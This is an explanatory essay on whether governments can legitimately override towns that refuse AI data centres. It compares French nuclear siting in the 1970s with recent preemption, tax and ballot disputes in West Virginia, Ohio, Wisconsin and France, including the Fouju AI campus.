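# What Fast-Tracked Nuclear Siting Teaches About Overriding Local Consent for AI Infrastructure

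## What does it mean to override local consent, and how can legitimacy be judged?

Overriding local consent means that a higher level of government permits a facility in a town or county that has refused it, or that never had the power to refuse. France did this with nuclear power. On 6 March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced 13 power stations on which work would start within two years, with six or seven more to follow every year until the end of the decade, according to Cornwell's *Plea for moratorium French atomic power plan produces much opposition* (*Financial Times*, spring 1975). Villages on the list of sites could give an opinion, but the state made the decision. In Wisconsin Rapids, a small city in the American Midwest, the council had the power to refuse. On 20 October 2026 it voted 7–0 against a permit for a very large data centre on the site of the city's old paper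 mill, according to Conley's *Wisconsin Rapids common council says 'no' to data center permit* (2026). Eleven days earlier the city had begun a one-year moratorium on new data centre proposals.

Governments that want data centres quickly now face many such refusals, and some are taking the decision away from towns or being advised to. This may strengthen or weaken the public standing of those who govern AI, and the effect may take decades to appear. The French nuclear programme is old enough to show the long-term effects of overriding local consent.

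An AI data centre is a warehouse, or a campus of warehouses, full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a large AI centre can exceed 100 MW, as much as 100,000 households use. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates that the chips at an Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 MW. That is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. About one in five of these estimates may be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

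Governments want such sites because they expect AI to reshape economic growth and industrial competitiveness. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030. It also finds that planning systems are struggling with the number of applications and that communities are pushing back, and it recommends shorter permitting. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a one-year permit delay is long relative to the schedule.

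### A ladder of consent

Ways of giving local people a say differ mainly in who decides when they object. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight of them by how much power citizens hold, using examples from American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. On the lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to win people over. Informing, consultation and placation let people hear and speak, but officials still decide. Partnership lets citizens negotiate, and delegated power and citizen control give them most or all of the decision-making power. Disputes over siting, which covers both choosing a place for a facility and permitting its construction, need a scale with fewer levels.

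| Rung | What the host community can do | What happens if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn about the project | The government goes ahead if it wishes |
| Consultation | Give its views at hearings, in surveys or in public debates | The government listens, and may still permit the project |
| Negotiated agreement | Bargain over payments, noise limits or design | It depends on whether the government can proceed without a deal |
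| Referendum | Vote on the project | A binding vote stops it; an advisory vote works like consultation |
| Veto | Refuse, through its council or by a vote | The project stops, unless a higher government changes the law |

The name officials give a process can mislead people about its rung on Arnstein's ladder. Flamanville, a Normandy village shortlisted for a reactor, was so divided that its mayor called a vote for 6 April 1975 on whether to accept it. Cornwell reported that the prefect, who represents the central state in a French department, banned the word "referendum", so the mayor had to call the vote a "consultation". The villagers could cast the same ballots under either name, but "consultation" made clear that the result was not binding. Arnstein describes a public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, that officials called participation in planning. They asked 300 residents to raise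 their hands for or against each part of a plan, including a health clinic, that the residents had had no part in writing.

A higher government can override local consent at any rung of the ladder. It can limit communities to information and consultation, then permit the facility over their objections, as France did in the 1970s. Or it can change the law to remove a community's veto, which Americans call preemption. This probably provokes more resentment, since the town loses a power that it has used or expected to use. A ban can also override local wishes. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who favoured a two-year state moratorium on data centres acknowledged that it would also bind communities willing to host them, according to Martinez (2026), in *Wisconsin Rapids Becomes Flashpoint In State's Data Center Backlash*.

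### Who has the better claim to decide?

The case for central decision starts with projects that benefit a country but harm the town that hosts them. Suppose a data centre is worth $100 million to a country of 1,000 towns, spread evenly, and costs its host town $5 million in noise and lost land. Each town gains $100,000 wherever the data centre is built, so every town refuses to host it, and the country loses a project worth $95 million on balance. A national government answers to all 1,000 towns and can weigh the total benefit against the local cost. Nuclear waste poses the same problem. *The roles of the state and social licence to operate* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2020) found that in Finland, France and Sweden, a waste repository is a local solution to a national problem.

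The same arithmetic supports a different remedy. The other 999 towns could pay the host $5 million, at about $5,000 each, and everyone would be better off. So the incentive to refuse justifies override only with a further premise, such as that bargaining may take too long or that a town with the one suitable site may hold out for an enormous sum. Residents may also see the payment as a bribe, a criticism that Lehtonen and colleagues report of benefit schemes for nuclear sites.

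The central case also needs the national benefit to be real, and much of the public doubts that it is for data centres. Martinez reports that 73% of Americans in a July 2026 Marquette Law School survey said the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits, up from 62% in January. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11% would support an AI data centre in their own community. People therefore seem to object to more than living near one, and a town that refuses is hardly dodging a burden that the rest of the country wants somebody to carry. Governments can reply that voters undervalue benefits that come late or are spread thinly. They may be right, but they would then be overruling the national public as well as the town.

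Local residents can object that they bear harm they did not choose. Residents of American towns worry about noise, water, pollution, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. Matt Zacher, the mayor of Wisconsin Rapids, does not oppose all data centres, but told Conley that if the city let a bad one in, "we are living with it for the next 20, 50, 70 years". A small town can also lose every national vote, and the majority has little reason to look closely at harm it will never feel. Residents also know things that a ministry does not, such as how much noise would be tolerable at a former mill site in the middle of their town.

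But a town's boundary doesn't perfectly match who bears the harm, because noise and new power lines cross into neighbouring places whose residents have no vote in the host town. Even within the host town, a project can have the approval of municipal leaders and local businesses but not of citizens' movements, as Lehtonen and colleagues point out. Any claim of local consent therefore depends on whose approval is counted.

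### Legitimacy, support, trust and acquiescence

Legitimacy is the public's belief that those who decide are entitled to decide, even when people dislike the decision. Support is approval of a technology or a project. Trust is the belief that operators and regulators are competent, honest and act in the public's interest. Acquiescence is the absence of resistance, whatever the reason. One person can show any combination of the four. A villager may welcome the jobs at a reactor, doubt that the operator would admit to a leak, think that the government in Paris had no right to choose the site, and never protest. A poll about nuclear power alone would count this villager as a supporter and miss the distrust and the objection to who chose the site.

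Researchers on mining and other heavy industry use a related idea, the social licence to operate, which is a community's approval of a project beyond what the law requires. Lehtonen and colleagues distinguish it from the legal licence, which the authorities grant, and the political licence, which is the support of national decision-makers. Override happens when a project has the legal and political licences and goes ahead without the social one. The social licence comes in degrees, from withdrawal through tolerance and approval to a community seeing the project as part of its own identity. In the model that Lehtonen and colleagues use, any social licence requires at least a fair sharing of costs and benefits, and approval also requires either fair procedure or a record of kept promises. They define legitimacy more narrowly, as the host community's acceptance of a project as fair. The broader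 sense matters for AI governance because a government can win acceptance for one site and still damage its own authority, or lose a site and keep that authority.

Lehtonen, Prades and colleagues (2022) argue in *Introduction to the special issue “Trust, mistrust, distrust, and trust-building”* that people who work on nuclear policy overlook the dangers of too much trust and the value of watchful mistrust. They distinguish this vigilance from dysfunctional distrust, but admit that researchers do not yet know when one turns into the other. So when a survey finds low trust in a nuclear operator, it may be measuring useful vigilance among citizens.

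People can grant legitimacy on different grounds. Writing about the European Union, Fritz Scharpf (1999) distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, from output legitimacy, which comes from laws and policies that solve problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process in between. Schmidt's addition extends Lincoln's government of, by and for the people to government *with* the people. It depends on whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get the information, and whether organised groups have real access and influence.

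A government that overrules a town can appeal to all of these. It can promise growth or cheap electricity, point to its own election, and hold an open inquiry before it decides. Its election is the weakest justification, because the town council won an election too. The legitimacy of the decision therefore has to depend more on results and fair process than it would in an ordinary national decision.

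Because results take years to appear, people can judge only who decided and how on the day of the decision, and a government that overrules them may look bad on both counts. Twenty years of safe operation and low bills might restore its legitimacy, but might not if people remember how the decision was made for longer than they notice the benefit. Schmidt holds that a gain or loss of legitimacy on one ground affects the others. For instance, an accident that an operator concealed would hurt confidence in both the results and the process.

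### What would count as evidence

Surveys repeated over decades are the best single record of legitimacy, provided that pollsters keep asking the same questions and ask about support and trust separately. Arnstein distrusted surveys used alone. Poor women in American cities repeatedly told interviewers that they most wanted small playgrounds, but most did not know they could have asked for other things, such as free health insurance. A poll that asks people whether they want a data centre nearby without mentioning what they might get in return has the same weakness.

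Votes carry consequences, so people may take them more seriously, but someone has to choose the question. *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) counts more than 40 local votes on data centres in the United States in November 2026, only one of which went in the data centres' favour. These results measure opposition to data centres. They are weak evidence of whether voters would accept a state's right to overrule them, and campaigners presumably chose places where they expected to win. Whalen reports a finding from the same elections that bears more directly on AI governance, an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question doesn't separate AI from data centres, but the result suggests that the dispute has spread beyond local politics.

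Protest shows how strongly some people feel but not how many agree with them, and a quiet town may be content or may have given up. A resident who sues objects to the decision but still accepts the court's authority, so how the losing side responds to the ruling is a better guide to legitimacy than the lawsuit. Repealed laws and abandoned sites are stronger evidence that a decision lacked legitimacy, because a government gives up something when it retreats. But governments also abandon power stations when demand falls.

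Overriding local consent would build legitimacy if, years later, former opponents accepted that the government had the right to decide, the law survived a change of government, and the next project met less resistance. It would erode legitimacy if people's anger shifted from the project to the institutions. Signs of this would be that trust fell even though the plants ran well, opponents of one site also fought the next, or parties won elections by promising repeal. Trust in government changes for many other reasons, so each of these signs needs to be compared with earlier years or with places that decided differently.

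Completing a project does not settle whether overriding local consent was legitimate. In Saline Township, Michigan, Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital are developing a very large data centre while a resident and her attorney ask the state tax commission to stop its tax break, arguing that the township skipped required steps (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*, 2026). In Illinois, a judge on 6 November 2026 dismissed a lawsuit against a county board's zoning approval for another data centre (Raju, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling removes an obstacle to that project, but it does not show that the neighbours agreed to it.

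Even Wisconsin Rapids nearly had no say. Zacher told Martinez that the city could not ban data centres through zoning, and that its only control over the private sale of the mill site came from requiring a special permit. Without that requirement, a data centre might now be going up there without a vote, and an outsider might assume the city had agreed to it.

Surveys of local support for a plant become harder to interpret over time, because some opponents move away and people who work there move in. A survey taken near a reactor after thirty years can find a supportive town even though few residents ever changed their minds.

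## Who can overrule an American town that refuses a data centre?

Wisconsin Rapids could refuse a data centre because its zoning required a special permit for the old mill site. Most American towns and counties have some power of this kind, since they decide through zoning what owners may build and usually issue the building permits. States handle many of the environmental permits. State or local regulators generally set electricity rates, according to News From The States, and in some states an energy commission also decides where the largest users may connect to the grid. Such a commission can in effect dictate where data centres go, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

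The federal role is small. Data centres fall mostly under local and state siting authorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Federal agencies become involved when a project uses federal land, fills in a wetland or needs an interstate gas pipeline.

A state can overrule a town far more easily than the federal government can. Towns and counties get their powers from the state, so a legislature can usually take zoning power back with an ordinary law, although some state constitutions protect local control. Congress can act only under the powers listed in the US Constitution, and it cannot order state or local officials to carry out federal policy. A president acting alone has even less power, because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a town's ordinance.

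Residents can also lose to their own local government without any higher government overruling anyone, as happened in Box Elder County, Utah. In spring 2026 the county commission voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data centre, more than twice the size of Manhattan, despite local protests.

### What the July 2025 order can and cannot do

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order to speed up data centre construction. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand, if its main backer has committed at least $500 million, or if it protects national security. Four cabinet secretaries can also designate projects, and the order sets no criteria for their choice, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The power lines, gas pipelines and turbines that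 serve data centres can qualify too.

Most of the order concerns federal paperwork. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Trump directed agencies to find or create "categorical exclusions" for data centres, which exempt classes of action from the full study. Agencies must also presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them enough control to require a study. Other projects can join FAST-41, a programme in which agencies publish a permitting timetable and are supposed to keep to it. Officials can also assess how common construction work affects endangered species once for the next ten years, instead of separately at each site.

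The order also directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal sites, and the Secretary of Defense may lease land on military bases to developers. The Energy Department had already asked companies in April 2025 how they might build AI infrastructure on its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

None of this overrides a town's zoning, and MultiState found that it also leaves state permits and utility regulation unchanged. States that run their own air-quality programmes have kept their review timetables. Grid connection, one of the most persistent causes of delay, is largely outside the order. If the Wisconsin Rapids mill site qualified, the Environmental Protection Agency could speed up its review of any old pollution there, but the council's 7–0 vote against the permit would still stand.

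The order can still weaken residents' position. A federal environmental study gives neighbours information about a project and often a chance to comment on it. When a project skips the study, they lose that information and any chance to comment that came with it, even if their town keeps its veto.

### West Virginia takes the decision away from counties

West Virginia has gone much further. In 2025 its legislature passed House Bill 2014 (HB 2014) to attract data centres and microgrids, which are private power systems built to serve a particular site. The law covers "high impact" data centres, which *West Virginia Code §11-6N* defines as those that reserve at least 90 MW for computers and supporting equipment and enter service on or after 1 July 2025. Nearly any large AI site would meet that definition.

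West Virginia legislators declared that they meant "to occupy the whole field" of regulating certified data centres. Under *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b*, counties and towns may not apply their rules on zoning, noise, lighting, views or land use to these sites, inspect their buildings or require a licence. Where another state law would normally require a town's consent, the project can go ahead without it.

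The law also limits what local people can find out. Officials certify a project within 14 days of its notice, according to the State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025), and information a company marks as confidential business information is exempt from public records requests. A county therefore has no permit to bargain over and may not learn much about the project before construction begins.

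A data centre still pays counties and towns the ordinary property tax rates, city service fees and utility charges. It must also follow the state building code, although the section that removes local inspectors names no one to replace them.

Supporters of the law argue that developers need one predictable set of rules. Chris Morris, who directs the state's Data Economy Office, told West Virginia Public Broadcasting (*As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked*) that this would help the state compete nationally and that a state liaison would address local concerns. Legislators also cited jobs, competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. The argument for predictability has some force, since a developer in a hurry may avoid a state where each of the 55 counties can write its own rules.

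Critics reply that the promise of no local rules appeals most to companies that would have broken them. Julie Bolthouse, who works on land use at a Virginia conservation group, warned that West Virginia would get "the worst players". A local development official told WV MetroNews (2025) that data centre projects were already under way in the state without the law, and that the law undercut counties that had courted developers for months or years. By summer 2026 at least five large projects were in some stage of development, but it is not known how many would have come anyway.

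### Where the tax money goes

HB 2014 also changes who gets the tax revenue from a data centre. Building one greatly raises the taxable value of the site, and the county, its schools and any town would normally share the tax on the increase. Until the end of 2055, half of that new revenue will instead go to a fund for cutting the state income tax. The host county gets 30%, all the state's counties share 10% according to population, and two other state funds get 5% each.

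In *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools*, Allen, Bastress and O'Leary (2025) calculated what this would mean for a hypothetical $2 billion data centre in rural Tucker County. Two of them work for a policy institute critical of the law, and the third is a retired law professor.

| Who receives the new property tax each year | Before HB 2014 | Under HB 2014 |
|---|---|---|
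| The county's schools | $9.31 million | Nothing |
| The county commission | $6.19 million | $4.65 million |
| State funds and other counties | Nothing | $10.85 million |

State aid would replace most of the $9.3 million the schools would lose, because West Virginia tops up the budgets of districts that raise little tax. Allen and colleagues put the net loss at $1,876,148 a year, or $1,914 per pupil. They also argue that the arrangement is unconstitutional. The state constitution caps the state's own property tax at one cent per $100 of value, and they consider a local tax whose proceeds the state takes to be a state tax, far above that cap.

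West Virginia does nearly the reverse of having everyone who benefits pay the host. The host county lives with the data centre, while most of the new revenue goes elsewhere, much of it to cut taxes for people who live far from the site. One local official told legislators that counties would "shy away" from such projects, but under the law counties can no longer block them.

### What the counties did next

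Rick Handley, president of the Mason County Commission, objected to having no control over when and where more data centres arrive. "And we can't do anything," he told Johnson (2026) in *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*. He does not oppose data centres themselves, and said he appreciated the money and job training that came with the Monarch Compute Campus, which the company Nscale is building near the town of Point Pleasant.

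In August 2026 West Virginia's governor, Patrick Morrisey, and legislative leaders announced seven principles for the state's data centre programme, as the News and Sentinel reported in *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles* (2026). Morrisey's plan makes collaboration with local communities a pillar of the process. But Johnson found that key parts of the plan were not legally binding, so a county that felt ignored would have nothing to enforce.

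Counties looked for powers they still had. On 18 September 2026 Berkeley County sent the state attorney general a ten-page letter, described in *County wants more specifics on local control of high-impact data centers* (McElhinny, 2026). Federal law requires local authorities to control stormwater, which includes reviewing runoff plans and inspecting sites, but state law now appears to forbid the county to do either at a certified data centre. The county asked whether obeying state law would break federal law. On 9 October the attorney general declined to answer, citing pending litigation.

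Putnam County took a softer approach. After Google announced a data centre in the town of Buffalo, the county commission passed a resolution in September stating that developers should pay their full utility costs, protect water supplies and limit light and noise. The commission cannot enforce it. Jordan Charbonneau, a county resident, called the resolution "a good sign" in Johnson's *Data center construction continues despite local pushback* (2026), but doubted that it would mean anything under the state law.

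### The Monarch campus and its pipeline

Charbonneau and her husband, Scott Lanham, live on an off-the-grid farm that took them three years to build. The farm is far from the Google site, but the state has approved a gas pipeline across their land to power the Monarch campus in neighbouring Mason County. Hope Gas, a local distributor, put the pipeline's cost at $250 million, according to ENR's *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction*. As the host county, Mason will get 30% of Monarch's new property tax, while Putnam County, where the couple live, will get only its part of the 10% that all counties share.

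West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported that Monarch would have a first stage of 1.3 gigawatts (GW) on 2,000 acres, with possible growth to 8 GW. The largest coal-fired power station in Ohio, just across the river, produces 2.6 GW. In May 2026 runoff from the construction site flooded the yard of neighbours Randy and Marsha Frame. After heavy rain on 11 July, muddy water again flowed from the site onto neighbouring properties. Three days later the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection issued an enforcement order, which it announced in *WVDEP Issues Enforcement Order Following Stormwater Violations* (2026).

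State oversight worked at Monarch in that inspectors came and acted quickly, but they acted after the water had reached people's homes. Berkeley County fears it can no longer do this kind of runoff inspection. The Frames want to stay, but 60% of the homeowners in their neighbourhood have agreed to sell to the developers.

Residents have protested and filed legal challenges in Mason, Mingo and Tucker counties, according to Government Technology. Democrats hold less than a tenth of the seats in the legislature, and their party chair, Mike Pushkin, has promised to make restoring local control a priority in the next session. Some members of the Republican supermajority that passed the law also showed interest in reforming it within about eighteen months, before the first large data centre had opened. Talking about reform commits legislators to little, and the law could easily survive.

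### Other states and voters move the other way

Few states now seem likely to copy West Virginia. In September 2026 Christian Britschgi, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, compared data centres with housing. States have had some success overruling towns that block new homes, because state politicians tend to want growth more than local ones do. Britschgi expects overruling towns to fail for data centres, since governors who once courted them are now restricting them too. The comparison suggests that preemption works politically when the wider electorate wants what the town refuses, but on data centres that electorate often agrees with the town.

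New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order in 2026 that temporarily stops construction of new data centres across the state, citing their use of energy and water. Even a town that wants a data centre must now wait. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for one project that already had approval. She said she would otherwise have signed it.

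Most state legislation is milder. Legislators in all 50 states introduced more than 200 bills on data centres in 2025 and enacted more than 40, according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026). MultiState counted 27 states considering bills on very large electricity users in 2026. Most of these bills would make developers pay for the new power infrastructure they need, and California, Ohio and Utah have already passed such laws. Several of the bills apply from 10 MW, a tenth of the federal order's threshold, so they would reach many sites that the president's programme does not cover.

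Local governments have been more direct. Montgomery County, Maryland, passed an 18-month pause on data centre development, and Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted stricter zoning in October 2026. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of data centre projects in 2025. That figure counts projects delayed by only a few months along with those that were blocked, so it probably overstates the lasting effect.

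Voters went against data centres on 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, according to a count by the elections website Ballotpedia that Giella (2026) reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Some of the 27 change the law, while others only record an opinion that the council is free to ignore.

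### Trenton, Ohio, tests whether a vote can undo a permit

New rules often arrive too late to apply to the project that prompted them. On 12 November Bethlehem's planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data centre that residents opposed. The developers had applied before stricter zoning took effect, so the commission had to judge the application by the old ordinance, its chairman said.

Voters in Trenton, Ohio, have tried to stop a project that is much further along. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. According to the developer, Prologis, the city then approved plans from September 2025 for a building of nearly a million square feet that would draw 250 MW, and issued a zoning certificate on 16 December. A resident appealed against the site plan's approval on 29 April 2026. Prologis contends that the city kept issuing permits while the appeal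 was pending. The appeal failed in June.

The opponents then turned to the ballot. By the unofficial count, about 80% of voters on 3 November backed Issue 17, which amends the city charter to ban any data centre that needs more than 25 MW. On 9 November lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke Prologis's zoning certificate. Three days later Prologis sued the city in federal court. By 17 November the city had promised to defend itself against the lawsuit and was still reviewing the residents' demand.

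Prologis argues that it has vested rights. A builder who obtains a valid permit and spends heavily because of it can normally finish the project under the old rules, because otherwise no one could safely rely on a permit. The company says it has spent more than $42 million and calls the project "substantially constructed". It also argues that applying the amendment to the project would be unconstitutional. The residents' case is easier to make politically than legally. Lorie Blankenship, who leads a local campaign group, says that city officials were not open about the project and that residents should have had the chance to approve it.

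Trenton's voters overruled their city government, and a judge may now overrule the voters to protect a private company's rights. No state or federal official has overruled the city. If Prologis wins, ballot measures will stop only later projects, and developers will have good reason to get their permits early and quietly. If it loses, permits will give developers less protection in places where residents can put a ban on the ballot, and developers may ask legislatures for laws like West Virginia's. The city could also settle by paying Prologis to leave, though taxpayers might object.

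### Three ways the federal government might override a refusal

Trump still supports data centres, though many governors have lost confidence in them. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor". Both his supporters and his opponents have examined how he or Congress might go beyond the 2025 order.

**Defence and emergency powers.** *How Trump can fight data center bans* (Overcash, 2026) argues that Trump already has the legal tools to override state moratoria and only needs to use them quickly. Such powers are attractive because a president could act quickly, without a vote in Congress. The best-known law of this kind is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president put defence orders ahead of others and direct scarce materials. Congress wrote it to steer industry rather than land use, so using it against a zoning ban would stretch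 it. The Supreme Court has stopped a president on similar ground before, ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

A town or state would certainly sue over an emergency order, and the lawsuit might use up the time the order was meant to save. An emergency order also gives residents no hearing or vote, so its justification would have to rest almost entirely on the national benefit, which much of the public doubts. The AI Now Institute, in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power*, wants Congress to state plainly that a president cannot use emergency powers to override local zoning or permitting of data centres. This suggests that opponents do not trust existing laws to prevent it.

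The 2025 order already uses federal land, a route with a much firmer legal basis. The Constitution gives Congress broad power over federal property, and a town's zoning has little force on a military base. A private tenant may not be fully exempt from state and local rules, however. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock*, a 1987 case about a mine in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that federal law did not automatically bar California from requiring an environmental permit from a private company.

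Federal land also has practical limits. A data centre on a base still needs power and water, often from off the base, and state regulators still control much of that supply. Neighbours would hear the noise and share the grid, while the federal government pays no local property tax on the land, although some states tax private tenants on it. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes binding conditions on such projects, which might give neighbours some protection but not a veto.

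Congress could settle the matter more openly by passing a new law. According to the news service Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, the most direct power available is the power to regulate commerce between the states. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as part of interstate commerce, and the internet depends on data centres, so Congress could probably regulate where they go. It could then remove state and local limits altogether, or only those stricter than a federal standard. No court has yet ruled on data centres themselves, and analysts told Davidson (2026) that misjudging federal authority could lead to complicated legal battles.

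Congress could override a local rule that blocks a data centre, as it did for mobile phone masts in the 1996 Telecommunications Act, but it could not order a council to issue a permit, because the Constitution forbids it to command state and local officials. It could also offer money to states that cooperate, provided the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and leave states a real choice to refuse.

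The case for a new law is that elected representatives of the whole country would make the decision in public. But Congress has already declined to pass a broader measure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked state and local AI laws for ten years. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that it would take away states' authority over the permitting and construction of data centres, according to Center for American Progress Action. In July the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch, and a later attempt to attach similar language to a defence bill also failed. The Senate vote was on AI laws in general, so it does not show how senators would vote on siting alone.

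A December 2025 executive order called for a federal law to displace state AI laws, but made an exception for state laws on data centres. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that this exception does not apply to another part of the order, which has agencies look for funding to withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws.

Later officeholders would also inherit a federal siting power and might use it to stop data centres. One bill in the current Congress would bar construction of new AI data centres, and others would make them get electricity from outside the grid or water from somewhere other than the local utility. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with this Congress. The members of the next Congress will have won their seats in the same election in which 40 of 41 local measures went against data centres.

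## How are France and Britain moving data-centre decisions to the state?

The French and British governments have more power to override local planning decisions than an American president, who cannot cancel a town's zoning by executive order. In France, Parliament sets mayors' powers and has just transferred one of them to the state. In England, ministers' power to overrule a council's refusal long predates AI data centres, and they have recently used it several times. The British cases here are English because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely run their own planning systems.

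### How a decree takes the building permit from a French mayor

Two officials normally decide on a French data centre. The mayor issues the building permit under a land-use plan adopted by the commune or a group of communes. The prefect issues the environmental permits, which cover equipment and substances such as backup generators and refrigerants. To refuse a building permit, the mayor must cite a planning rule, and the developer can contest the refusal in court. In Le Bourget, near Paris, the mayor withdrew a data centre's building permit on 12 June 2026. The Tribunal administratif de Montreuil's *Ordonnance du 28 juillet 2026* (2026) records that the developer, Segro, asked a judge to suspend the withdrawal.

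A 2023 French law on green industry created the status of "project of major national interest" to speed up large industrial and infrastructure projects, according to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers* (2026). The law of 26 May 2026 on simplifying economic life (no. 2026-403, Article 35) opened that status to data centres. The environmental lawyer Arnaud Gossement explains what it changes in *Centres de données (data centers)* (2026).

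The government first gives a particular data centre the status by decree. The prefect, who represents the state, then handles the building permit application instead of the mayor. Since the prefect already decides on the environmental permits, the commune no longer controls any major permission.

A developer whose project would harm protected species needs an exemption, which requires showing, among other things, an overriding public interest in the project. For some projects, the government can recognise that interest early by decree, which makes later permits harder to challenge. Parliament did not extend this power to data centres, even those of major national interest. Their developers must still make the case for each site, and opponents can dispute it in court.

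Article 35 also lets the authority that decides on a building permit refuse it because of "structural tensions" over water. That authority is usually the mayor for an ordinary data centre but the prefect for one of major national interest, so a village worried about its water supply has to persuade the state to refuse the permit. Data centres that draw electricity from the transmission grid without a limit on their power must also pay an extra contribution.

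The Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect, reviewed this one before its publication on 27 May. Article 35 appears in the published law, so the Council did not strike down the rules described here. Litigants can usually still challenge a provision on constitutional grounds if the Council did not specifically review it.

The French law is much narrower than West Virginia's HB 2014, which exempts every certified data centre from local rules. A French decree covers one project and changes who applies the rules more than the rules themselves. Gossement doubts the law will simplify much, given the conditions Parliament added. But it does remove the commune's power to refuse a project, and the government chooses when to use the law.

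### Fouju, a village that said yes

The largest French project, a €50 billion AI campus in Fouju, did not need an override because the local council wanted it. Fouju is a village of about 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. In planning documents from September 2025, the commune said it wanted to contribute to the country's digital transition by hosting data centres (Commune de Fouju, 2025).

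The campus would put about a dozen data centres and a training building on a business park of roughly 70 hectares, according to the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP, 2026), which organises debates on large projects. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* lists the funders as the Emirati investment fund MGX, France's state investment bank, the French AI company Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

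The regional environmental authority, which gives a non-binding opinion on such projects, described the scale as "extraordinary" and estimated the campus's consumption at about 850 MW, close to the output of one of France's smaller nuclear reactors. In a question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, an MP gave the announced capacity as 1.4 to 1.6 GW. The 850 MW figure may reflect expected use and the higher one the site's capacity, but either would make Fouju one of the largest electricity users in the country.

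#### A consultation after the announcement

*Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), a timeline from Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the group of communes that includes Fouju, shows how the project proceeded.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2025 | Announcement of the campus at Choose France, the government's investment summit |
| 13 October to 23 November 2025 | Voluntary consultation under the CNDP |
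| 4 November to 4 December 2025 | Consultation on changing Fouju's land-use plan |
| 26 January 2026 | "Fast Track" contract to connect the campus to the national grid |
| 30 April to 30 May 2026 | Public inquiry into the plan change and the permits |
| 23 July 2026 | Approval of the plan change |
| 29 July 2026 | Environmental permits from the prefect |
| 28 August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
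| September 2026 | Start of work, with the first phase due in early 2028 |

The autumn consultation included two public meetings, two workshops, a webinar and a stand at a local hypermarket, and three commissioners held five public sessions during the inquiry. But the first public meeting took place five months after the announcement, and the grid contract came three months before the inquiry opened. Pattanaik (2026), in *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site*, reported a construction contract worth over €120 million on 3 June, four days after the inquiry closed and eight weeks before the environmental permits. Developers often sign contracts before they have permits and accept the risk of refusal, but anyone who had just written to the commissioners could reasonably suspect that the decision was already made.

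All of this was consultation on the ladder of consent. The council could have opposed the project, but residents had no vote on it. France held municipal elections in March 2026, ten months after the announcement, and Jonathan Wochenmayer, who supports the campus, was mayor that June. Voters had a chance to choose someone else, so this is some evidence of local consent, although many issues affect village elections.

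#### Hopes and fears in the village

Fouju, a village of 650 people, has an annual budget of €650,000. Running costs take 90% of it, leaving about €65,000 a year for everything else. The mayor expects the campus to bring in millions, and villagers told AFP, in a report carried by Terra Daily, that they might spend the money on pavements, the school or home help. The project's backers also promise 300 to 500 jobs, which is a lot for a village that size, though residents might get few of them.

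Wochenmayer also argued that other projects proposed for the land would have brought more traffic, and said the site is 2.8 km from the village. Giuliano Del Negro, 68, who moved to Fouju for the quiet, wanted the village to stay as it is and feared disruption during construction and new housing afterwards. Around 100 people held a protest picnic at the end of May.

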